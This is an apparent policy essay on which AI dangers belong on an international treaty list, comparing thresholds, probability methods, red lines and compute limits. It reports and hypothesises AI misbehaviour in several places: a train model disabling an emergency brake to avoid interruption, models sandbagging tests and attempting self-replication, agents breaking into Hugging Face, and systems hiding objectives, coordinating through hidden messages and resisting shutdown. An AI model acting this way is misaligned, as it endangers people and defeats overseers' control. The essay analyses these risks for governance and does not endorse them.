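Suppose first that a frontier model directing trains in one country misreads a signal and causes a collision that kills 60 people. The toll exceeds the threshold in California's SB 53, but the risk of such an accident falls outside the law's definition because the model has not helped with a weapon or evaded control, and a collision caused by error is neither murder nor assault. The original New York bill would also have excluded the collision, because 60 deaths is below its threshold of 100. The collision might have met that bill's requirements for how the harm was caused, since its list of crimes included some that require only recklessness or gross negligence. The toll is also far below OpenAI's threshold.

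By the other criteria, too, this is a national disaster and a matter for national law. The deaths are permanent, but the railway can stop the trains within an hour. The harm stays in the country whose government approved the system, and that country's courts can order compensation, however inadequate.

Investigators might then discover that the model had disabled the emergency brake to avoid interruption. The toll would still be 60 people in one country, so the collision itself would not be a catastrophe. It would be evidence of a catastrophic danger, though, because identical copies of the model might be running elsewhere with the same tendency. Other governments would need to know at once, and a shared limit might apply to the model if the behaviour could lead to a much larger loss of control.

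In the second case, a faulty update to an AI system that schedules freight closes ports in thirty countries for four days and costs businesses $2 billion. The loss is twice California's threshold, but much of it is missed trade, which may not count as damage to or loss of property. A scheduling error is also not one of the three listed behaviours. The loss is at most 1% of what OpenAI would count as a severe harm. The EU definition comes closest to covering it, because Recital 110 mentions disruptions of critical sectors.

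The failure crosses borders and moves faster than anyone can respond, but the average loss is about $67 million per country, the ports reopen, and customers can claim on contracts and insurance. Something similar happened without AI in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Technicians had nearly all of them running again within two weeks. Governments might want a common system for reporting such failures, which fits the voluntary technical layer in Stauffacher's design. A binding limit would be disproportionate unless the stoppage lasted long enough for food or medicine to run out.

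California's two figures alone, without the causes, would have put both cases on the shared list. Raising the figures would exclude these two, but it would also exclude smaller disasters that belong on the list because nobody can contain them.

### Three ways to treat probability

A shared limit can combine the likelihood and size of a possible harm in at least three ways.

A treaty could limit expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. It could instead limit the probability of any outcome above a set size, or ban certain AI capabilities or uses regardless of the probability of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that could supply the numbers for the first two kinds of limit, and traces the third to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines.

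These approaches can give contradictory answers. Imagine that one proposed treaty allows no system to cause more than 10 expected deaths a year. A second proposal allows at most a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance that a system will kill more than 1,000 people. A third bans any system that can help someone design a pandemic virus. Negotiators try the proposals on three invented systems:

| System | Yearly chance of disaster | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year | Proposal that forbids it |
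|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 1 in 5 | 100 | 20 | Expected harm only |
| Power-grid control | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | Chance of a large outcome only |
| Biology model that can help design a pandemic virus | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 5 | Absolute ban only |

Each proposal forbids one system and permits the other two. The limit on expected harm forbids the traffic system, whose accidents are frequent, fairly small and probably confined to one country. Because ordinary accidents can add up to a large expected toll, this limit fits badly with leaving other AI rules to each country.

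The limit on chance excludes such accidents, which suits a list of catastrophes. But it is the same for every outcome above 1,000 deaths, so the biology model passes even though its worst case is a thousand times worse than the power grid's. A sliding scale would correct this. If the permitted chance fell tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, the limit for 5 million deaths would be 1 in 50 million, and the biology model's risk would be 50 times the limit.

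Negotiators would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each system or to all of them together. If twenty systems each carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster per year, the chance of at least one disaster over ten years would be about 1 in 50. To cap the total risk, countries would have to divide a fixed allowance among themselves, and a country with many developers would want a larger share.

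The ban looks unreasonable if the estimated chance of one in a million is right. If the biology model helped researchers find drugs that save 1,000 lives a year, it would save far more people than it would be expected to kill, yet the treaty would still forbid it. The case for the ban is that nobody can check the estimate. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected toll would be 5,000 deaths a year, and the world might discover the mistake only after a pandemic. A ban avoids relying on the estimate, but it would also block some systems that would have done more good than harm.

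A treaty can use more than one method. Jackson and colleagues review one proposal that requires firm guarantees against a few categorically unacceptable events and uses probabilities for everything else. A shared list could then ban AI help with pandemic viruses and set a maximum probability for large infrastructure failures.

### When the terms have no numbers

Most thresholds that companies and governments use today contain no probability, and many contain no quantity at all. Jackson and colleagues agree that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in thresholds for biological weapons point to a real danger, but argue that they are not quantified enough to enforce consistently. One laboratory might find a 10% improvement in novices' test scores meaningful, while another might wait until the scores doubled. SB 53 has the same problem despite its exact figures, because someone still has to decide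 what counts as "expert-level" help and when a contribution is "material".

Numerical risk estimates are not yet reliable enough to solve this problem, according to the paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. A test score measures what a model can do, but the harm also depends on who uses the model, what they attempt and how well the target is defended. Nobody can check a forecast of an AI catastrophe against past ones, since none has occurred. Analysts can study only some of the ways a disaster might happen, so many current methods may give a lower bound on the risk, whereas a safety limit needs something closer to an upper bound.

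Most current risk models also treat the steps of an attack as independent, which can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an attacker using an AI model has a 1-in-10 chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 1 time in 1,000. But an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. In the extreme case, where an attacker who completes one step always completes the others, the attack succeeds 1 time in 10. A limit set between those values would permit the AI model under the first assumption and forbid it under the second.

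Governments could use a qualitative trigger until measurement improves. Jackson and colleagues note that modelling a risk is useful even before anyone can fully quantify it, because the work exposes hidden assumptions and shows which step of an attack is the bottleneck. The Code of Practice also endorses the precautionary principle where poor data prevent a complete assessment. Participants in the London discussion pointed out that some thresholds may always look arbitrary. For example, AI systems already help improve other AI systems, and no natural boundary separates a tolerable amount of such help from a dangerous one.

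A qualitative threshold can work, but governments would then argue over who applies it instead of over a number. If each government judged for itself whether uplift was meaningful, a country with a leading developer could keep finding that it was not. The treaty would have to name the experts who decide and set out what happens when they disagree. It would also have to say how to treat uncertain cases. Treating them as over the threshold could delay a useful medical model for years because of a suspicion, while treating them as safe would favor the developers who tested least.

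## Which AI dangers meet that test?

Under the working definition above, a danger belongs on the shared list if the harm would be large, would cross borders, and would be either irreversible or too fast for anyone to stop. Engineered diseases, major cyberattacks, loss of control and the use of AI in nuclear command come closest to meeting this definition. The evidence is uneven. AI agents have already broken into a company's computers without permission, but trials in biology give mixed results, and armed forces publish very little about nuclear command.

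### Who lists what

The Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) lists the four risks that Stauffacher drew on: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and irreversible loss of control. According to the ICT4Peace Foundation, the group argues that all four are hard to contain within one country, can escalate quickly, and may spread from one sector to others.

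The compact the group proposes covers fewer risks than its list. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026) describes minimum safeguards against "two ultimate dangers": AI that enables weapons of mass destruction, and irreversible loss of control. That leaves out manipulation and probably most cyberattacks. But according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Sundeep Waslekar, the report's main author, wants the compute threshold and related mechanisms to address all four risks. The Centre calls the four risks ones "nobody disputes", but it also describes loss of control as the most debated.

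The experts in the London discussion, part of the Athens Roundtable conference, produced a longer list. The Future Society groups their concerns into seven domains, or eight in an annex that counts children's safety separately. Much of the extra length is probably because the organisers asked which AI risks nobody should ever permit, rather than which risks need a treaty. The specific red lines won notable support in the discussion groups but not full agreement.

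| Danger | Strategic Foresight Group | The Future Society, on the Athens Roundtable |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Listed | Listed, with radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Cyberattack | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed |
| Mass manipulation | Listed | Listed, with psychological exploitation and children's safety |
| AI in nuclear command | Part of cyberattack | Part of military escalation |
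| AI control of power grids, water and finance | Not listed | Listed |
| Autonomous weapons | Not listed | Listed |
| Political surveillance and AI decisions in court | Not listed | Listed, as human rights and justice |
| Mass unemployment | Not listed | Not listed |
| Extreme concentration of power | Not listed | Not listed |

The Athens participants wanted to stop AI from running power grids, water systems or large financial services without human approval. Such a rule would mostly protect the country that adopted it, so each country could decide whether to adopt it, except where several countries share a grid or a market.

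Neither list includes mass unemployment or the concentration of power, but both dangers worry AI experts more generally. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would lead to catastrophe by 2030 if nobody introduced new safeguards. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

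The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the centralisation of power. The average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. When the experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, the average still exceeded 10% for five risks: those three, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures are the panel's beliefs, not measured frequencies. The scale also treats a $100 billion loss and a million deaths as equally "catastrophic", so an expert could choose that rating based on whichever was easier to imagine. The uncertainty ranges overlap too much to rank the leading risks reliably. The range is 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.1% to 24.8% for the centralisation of power.

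The experts gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even with safeguards. Anyone who takes these estimates at face value can't get a short list by asking only how likely and how large a harm is. They have to rely mostly on the other conditions, that a harm crosses borders and that nobody can contain or repair it.

### Biological and chemical weapons

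An engineered virus fits the definition best because it copies itself and travels with the people it infects. Making one has so far required years of training and access to a good laboratory. The Athens participants feared that an AI model could supply the expertise a novice with bad intentions would need to make one.

Early studies found little sign of this. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants, some of whom were given access to GPT-4. They did at most slightly better than those who had only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. RAND, an American research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model. But both studies used models that are now very old, and neither tested whether anyone could carry out a plan.

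The largest laboratory trial did test practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was harmless.

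Few people in either group completed the three core tasks: 4 of the 77 with AI and 5 of the 76 without it. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. AI helped much less with assembling pieces of DNA, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

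The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds. When they pooled results from all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62. They gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, so participants didn't have to obtain equipment and materials, as a real attacker would.

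AI helps novices far more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. The review cites a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. It also reports evidence that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from DNA that companies sell. AI seems to make up for a novice's lack of knowledge much more than for a lack of manual skill. How much protection the need for manual skill provides depends on how long laboratory work stays difficult, and services that automate it could shorten that time.

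The developer Reflection reports a newer result in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). A small trial compared how much an early version of its Beam model and a rival model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Graders checked each plan for 14 elements it would need to succeed in a laboratory, but nobody tried the plans out. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift.

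The trial can't support such a firm conclusion because, as Reflection acknowledges, the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. The choice of comparison is also a problem. If every developer compares its new model with the last one released, each may find only a small difference while the total amount of help keeps growing. Ten releases that each add 10% would multiply that help by about 2.6. A shared limit would need a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI.

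Epoch AI, a research institute, argues more broadly in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that most developers disclose so little about their biological tests that outsiders can't tell what the tests measure. It also thinks the tests arguably miss the physical obstacles that make sceptics doubt the danger. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

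Biological weapons still belong on the list, because a pandemic would be just as hard to contain if AI made one only slightly more likely. The evidence matters more for how strict the limit should be. Withholding a useful medical model is hard to justify if AI's effect on laboratory work might be zero, but reasonable if the true effect is near the top of the range in Hong's trial and later models have increased it.

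Chemical weapons are a weaker case because a chemical agent does not reproduce, so most of its victims would be near the place of release. But including them would add little to what states have already promised, because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapons themselves. Several Athens participants preferred to have courts interpret that treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as covering AI, because they feared a new negotiation would produce something weaker.

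### Cyberattack

A catastrophic cyberattack could begin when an AI system finds a software flaw that the developers don't know about. The system would write a program to exploit the flaw and attack many targets before anyone could patch them. Hospitals, banks and power companies in many countries use the same software, so a single flaw can expose all of them.

Attackers already use AI for part of this work. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy says that government intelligence teams have documented hostile states using frontier models to automate cyberattacks. The Centre does not say how much the models helped, so we cannot judge the size of the threat from its account.

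The Athens participants feared that AI systems would find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. They also worried about the models that companies and governments connect to their own data, since one compromised model could give an attacker access to much of an organisation. They wanted to keep frontier models away from sensitive national data and infrastructure until the models had passed rigorous security audits. An attacker with access to a power grid's controls could cause a catastrophe, though the theft of records alone rarely would.

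A limit on cyber capability would also affect defenders, who use the same skills to find and fix flaws. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability multiplied by consequence. Better tools for attackers raise only the threat. If AI doubled the threat but also helped defenders halve their vulnerability, the risk would stay the same. A government can reduce vulnerability at home without a treaty, by requiring hospitals to install security patches and power companies to keep manual controls.

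Cyberattacks also vary more in severity than pandemics. Most steal data or money, and victims usually recover. By the definition, cyberattacks belong on the shared list only if they could shut down essential services in several countries for long enough to kill many people. But a model capable of such an attack may look much the same in a test as one that is only very good at finding security flaws.

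### Loss of control

The Athens participants feared a system that hides its objectives and resists being shut down. If such a system copied itself to servers in several countries, the government of the country where it began could not remove it alone. The harm would then meet every condition in the definition.

Nobody has seen this happen in full. The ICT4Peace Foundation points to early signs in experiments, where models have completed some of the tasks involved in self-replication and have sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly in tests. Researchers often designed these experiments to provoke such behaviour.

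The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 went further, because OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's computers. Whether the attack counts as a loss of control depends on what OpenAI had told the agents to do and how easily it could stop them.

People who fear loss of control can point out that the agents attacked an outside company, which then had to defend itself. Sceptics can reply that breaking into one company is far from permanently escaping human control.

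The incident was not a catastrophe, as the sceptic says, but a system could cause one without grand plans. A system that resisted interruption only to finish its task could be as hard to stop as one built to seize power.

The Athens participants discussed several red lines for this danger. These would bar developers from letting a model update its own weights while in use, giving it direct access to the hardware it runs on or to large financial services, or deploying models that coordinate through hidden messages. Participants doubted that such rules would restrain a very capable system, which might find a back door or persuade people to act on its behalf. They also expected governments to claim exemptions for national security.

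Much of the disagreement is about where AI is heading. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes people who see AI as powerful but manageable from those who think current systems may lead to superhuman ones that nobody can control. It suggests asking what evidence would change each side's mind, and whether that evidence would arrive in time. For pandemics, laboratory trials can provide some warning, but the argument over loss of control might not be settled until it happens. That is the best reason to include loss of control despite the doubts.

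### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command covers the people and machines that detect an attack, advise leaders and transmit launch orders. The obvious fear is that a country might let AI order a launch. The Athens participants wanted an international ban on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon by itself, to prevent a "flash war" that begins and escalates before people can intervene.

Escalation could start much earlier, with a false alarm. Suppose an AI system examines 10,000 suspicious signals a year and wrongly reports an attack once in every 100,000. It would raise a false alarm about once every ten years. Because real nuclear attacks are rare, almost every alarm would be false, yet officers who had watched the system judge tens of thousands of signals correctly would be inclined to believe the alarm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and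 the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the report was wrong. A faster system might leave someone in his position less time to question such a report.

The danger grows if the other side also relies on AI. One country might put its forces on alert after a false alarm. Its rival's system might classify the alert as preparation for an attack and recommend that its leaders prepare too, which the first system would then detect. Both systems could be working as designed. A ban on automatic launch would leave the final decision to a person, but that person might have only a few minutes and no information except what came from the AI system.

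AI in nuclear command easily meets the definition, and a useful agreement would need only the few states with nuclear weapons. But this danger fits badly into a core that applies only above a compute threshold, because a warning system could be far smaller than a frontier model and still start a war. The limit would have to apply to the use of AI, whatever the size of the model. It would also be hard to check, because no nuclear power is likely to open its command system to foreign inspectors. The Athens participants noted that outsiders cannot easily tell whether an officer is making a decision or merely approving the machine's.

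### The disputed candidates

Mass manipulation is on both lists, and a campaign to influence a foreign election crosses a border. The Athens participants suggested barring the release of systems with "superhuman persuasion" abilities, which could quickly change the beliefs of whole populations. But they could not agree on what counts as "material" manipulation. Governments could also use a ban to silence opponents by calling their arguments manipulative. And societies can sometimes repair the damage. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after reports of foreign interference, and the country held a new election the following year.

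A narrower rule on manipulation might be workable. The Athens participants objected particularly to hidden loyalty, where a developer secretly designs a system to serve the developer's or a client's interests instead of the user's. Inspectors could look for that without judging anyone's opinions. For other kinds of manipulation, the case for national rules is stronger, at least until researchers can measure persuasion reliably. Participants proposed trials that compare people working alone, people with AI help, and AI alone.

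Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person's approval. Supporters of a shared limit argue that they could make killing much easier and escalate a conflict faster than commanders could follow. But a single autonomous weapon is far from catastrophic, and a large number would resemble other dangerous weapons that states regulate through separate treaties. Human approval can also mean very little, since an operator who approves 600 targets in a ten-hour shift spends an average of one minute on each. Countries are already negotiating over autonomous weapons at the UN, and adding them to a short AI treaty could lose the support of countries that are developing them.

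Mass surveillance is the hardest case for the definition. The Athens participants wanted to forbid the use of AI to monitor or target people for their political beliefs. Such surveillance could make a dictatorship nearly impossible to remove, which would be a large and irreversible harm. But the victims usually live under the government that chose to use it, so the harm doesn't cross borders as the definition requires. Even so, they haven't consented to it, and their own government is the one least likely to protect them.

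A treaty on catastrophic harm is still unlikely to help people under state surveillance. Governments that rely on surveillance would refuse to sign, or would sign and claim that they target only criminals. Human rights law already forbids much of what these governments do, and each country can decide for itself whether to sell them the technology. Surveillance is left off the shared list because this kind of treaty is a poor instrument against it, not because of any judgment about how serious it is.

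Mass unemployment can cross borders as well. A company in one country could release a system that replaces call-centre workers in another, whose government would then have to support them with less tax revenue. Trade and earlier machines had similar effects, which governments have mostly handled at home with taxes, benefits and training. Poorer countries have less money for such measures, so there is a good argument for international aid. But a prohibition would be hard to define, since the same system that removes jobs may make medicine or education much cheaper.

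Extreme concentration of power is a better candidate than unemployment. A company or government with far more capable AI than anyone else might coerce other countries or rig their markets, and those countries might have no way to recover. One panellist quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey of 272 experts, calls concentration of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

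It is hard to find a rule that would prevent this concentration of power. Testing a model doesn't show how much power its owner will have, and the states that would have to accept the limit include those most likely to gain from breaking it. Some shared limits could make concentration worse if the testing they require is so expensive that only a few companies can afford it. MIT suggests that guardrails on AI models alone may not solve problems of this kind, which may need competition policy and labour protections. A country can adopt those itself, although it may have little influence over a foreign company. The ban on hidden loyalties would help a little by making it harder for a developer to keep secret control of systems that other governments use.

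### Harm that builds up slowly

Judging dangers one at a time may be the wrong method. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could destroy civilisation or cause its irreversible decline. A decisive catastrophe comes from one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system escaping control, while an accumulative one builds through many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until it collapses under a further shock.

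Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake images and personalised propaganda have destroyed trust, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, whereas the world might have recovered from the blackout if the earlier harms had not weakened it.

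A list of separate dangers could miss this. Suppose that a society can absorb a shock of size 100, and that twenty changes due to AI each reduce that capacity by 4. None of the changes looks catastrophic on its own, so a treaty that restricted only catastrophic changes would permit all twenty. Together they reduce the capacity to 20, so a shock of 30, which the society could once have survived easily, would now cause a collapse.

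One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But most economies also recovered from the pandemic within a few years, so the example supports the objection too. Critics might also say that nobody can predict how so many small effects will combine. Kasirzadeh accepts that the model is complex but considers it more realistic than stories about a single runaway machine, and recommends testing it with simulations.

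The accumulative argument seriously challenges the claim that a short list covers the worst outcomes, but it is a much weaker argument for making the list longer. A prohibition needs an identifiable act to forbid, and banning all twenty changes would also ban whatever good they do. Countries can respond to a slow build-up in ways that would not work against a fast-spreading virus. After ten of the changes, the imaginary society could still absorb a shock of 60, so an attentive government would have time to restore some of what the society had lost, for example by retraining workers or building reserve power supplies.

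Kasirzadeh likewise proposes central control for decisive risks, with international monitoring of advanced AI and coordinated emergency responses. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses across the banking system. This split is close to Stauffacher's division between a binding core and looser cooperation. A shared limit might also prevent the final shock if it covered the cause, as it would for the cyberattack in the 2040 scenario. It would not help if the shock were a solar storm or an ordinary war.

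Monitoring helps only if somebody can tell when a society is close to collapse, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting those thresholds to later research. Governments may also hide signs of weakness in their banks or power grids, even though a collapse in one large country would hurt its neighbours. The duty to share such warnings may therefore have to be binding, even if every country can still choose its own remedy.

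## How can a catastrophic harm become a rule that inspectors can apply?

A treaty that simply forbade engineered pandemics would give inspectors nothing to check until people were already ill. Negotiators need to tie the prohibition to something inspectors can observe earlier. But the earlier it occurs, the less certain it is that harm would have followed.

### Four kinds of rule

A rule can apply to an outcome, to what people do with an AI system, to what the system does, or to what it is able to do. For a pandemic virus, the four might read as follows:

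| The rule applies to | Sample wording | What an inspector must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | No AI system may contribute materially to an outbreak that kills more than 1,000 people in two or more countries | Where the virus came from, and whether its makers could have managed without AI |
| Human use | No person may use an AI system to design or produce a virus capable of causing a pandemic | What the user asked, what they did with the answer, and why |
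| System behaviour | No AI system may give an unauthorised user workable instructions for making a listed virus, however the user asks | The system's answers to people who try hard to trick it |
| Capability | No developer may release a model that, without its safeguards, raises novices' success rate on harmless stand-in tasks by more than 10 percentage points over the internet alone | The results of a controlled trial |

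The outcome rule describes the harm exactly but does little to prevent it. It might help victims claim compensation, but only if someone could establish the cause, which can be difficult. Years after COVID-19 appeared, investigators still disagree about where the virus came from.

A rule on how people use AI works like criminal law. The World Economic Forum expects governments to enforce such rules mostly by punishing violations afterwards, but punishment won't deter an attacker who is willing to die. Inspectors would also need records of private conversations, and the developer has none for people who run an open-weight model on their own computers. But a ban on use covers models of any size or age, so it suits dangers such as AI in nuclear command.

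Inspectors can test a system's behaviour before release. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that a behavioural red line applies even when a user orders the system to cross it. With weapons advice, it is hard to decide what counts as crossing the line. The World Economic Forum points out that the effect of advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. For example, a paragraph that a teenager wouldn't understand could give a trained virologist the one step they were missing.

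The capability rule avoids this problem by specifying who the users are, but its result depends on which tasks are tested. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, few people completed the core tasks, and the share was almost the same with and without AI, so the models would have passed. If the test had covered only growing cells, the same models would have failed, because the AI group did 13.5 points better on that task, though the difference could have been due to chance. Drafters would have to choose the tasks before seeing any scores and say how certain a result must be.

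A capability rule also affects people who would use the same knowledge to make vaccines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that existing thresholds guide developers' actions as models improve but barely address who may use the resulting capability. A treaty could let licensed laboratories use a model that failed the test for general release, but this would work only while the developer kept the weights private.

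### Two attempts to name the limits

The IDAIS consensus statement of March 2024 proposes five red lines:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- No AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
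- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The line on power-seeking covers what a system does, and the one on weapons mainly covers how much it helps people develop them. The other three forbid an ability, so a system could break them without doing anything wrong. Copying files is simple for a computer, so an AI agent's ability to copy itself may depend mostly on whether the developer has given it access to its own weights. An inspector would therefore have to examine how the developer runs the system as well as the model itself.

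The OECD post considers self-replication fairly easy to define because it involves identifiable actions. Power-seeking is harder to define because a system might ask for more computing power simply to finish the job a user gave it. The post suggests counting an action as power-seeking if it leaves the system substantially more able to achieve goals in future, but an agent that installs useful software might meet that definition. In general, the post recommends describing one case that is clearly acceptable and one that clearly isn't, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them.

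The limit on cyberattacks may already be out of date. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. If the limit forbids the ability itself, Anthropic may have violated it by building the model, however carefully it acted afterwards. Treaty drafters would have to decide whether to forbid building such a model, releasing it, or releasing it without adequate safeguards.

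The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025 has much wider support, including more than 300 prominent people, but its main text lists no prohibitions. It describes the dangers and asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines". The accompanying questions and answers give examples. Those on human use include letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, using weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and passing off an AI system as a person. Those on system behaviour include helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, self-replication without permission, and systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of them. The campaign endorses none of these examples and leaves the wording to scientists and diplomats.

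Critics objected that these were not red lines. One argued, in an online exchange with the organisers, that a red line needs an identifiable point at which governments take drastic action, whereas the examples were merely bad things that AI might do. Models get steadily better at tests of self-replication, with no obvious point at which to stop them, and governments already use AI for mass surveillance. The critic invented a ban on AI systems that threaten the jobs of any substantial part of the population, and said it would have fitted in perfectly well with the examples. The critic's larger worry was that people had signed the same text while expecting very different policies.

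The organisers replied that the Call was only the first step, and that they had kept it broad to bring in as many influential people as possible. They did not think the lack of a natural boundary mattered much. Safety rules for aircraft and nuclear plants can set a limit such as a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and having a limit matters even if another number would have done as well. A technical body could work out the details and revise them as the science changed. The organisers also offered more precise examples from OpenAI's safety framework. Under one of them, if a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, further development would halt until adequate safeguards were in place.

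The organisers are right that a useful limit can be arbitrary, as most speed limits are. But somebody still has to choose the number, and the signatories may disagree on it. They include PauseAI, which campaigns to stop frontier development, and the chief information security officer of Anthropic, which builds frontier models. The organisers have since made at least one example more exact. Their cyber limit originally covered the uncontrolled release of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. It now also specifies, among other things, fully autonomous attacks on well-defended infrastructure and the discovery of software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. An inspector could begin to design a test from that, but could not yet decide what score should count as a failure.

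### Compute as an early warning

Governments use training compute as a stand-in for capability in rules that apply before training. An inspector can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² FLOP in around a week. The same chips would need about 190 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer who wants to finish within months needs many thousands of chips, which are hard to hide.

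The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Stauffacher proposes a band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 10 to 100 times higher and would cover only the frontier models trained with the most compute. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required reports at 10²⁶ FLOP. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy says South Korea and China both use a reference point near that figure.

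People disagree about whether such thresholds should rise or fall over time. In Europe, the pressure is mostly to raise them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on local companies (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. By April 2026 it had not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that the 10²⁶ threshold is meant to rise so that it affects only a few frontier systems.

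*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a compute threshold for catastrophic dangers has to fall if dangerous models can be trained below it. This can happen because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Raising the threshold keeps the number of regulated models small, but a treaty on catastrophic harm needs a threshold that falls to match a fixed level of danger, because a model that can help make a virus remains just as dangerous after better models appear.

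### How fast a threshold erodes

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *r* each year, the amount needed after *t* years is the original amount divided by *r* to the power *t*. For a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the results are:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
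| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

Developers could reach today's capability while staying below the EU's threshold in a little over two years at the threefold rate, or in about 15 months at the sixfold rate.

The time between reviews therefore affects where the threshold should start. Suppose governments review it every two years and the threefold rate holds. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ by the next review, so governments would have to set the threshold at that level now to keep catching it. That is close to the EU figure, which many people consider too low. At the sixfold rate, they would have to set it at 2.8 × 10²⁴.

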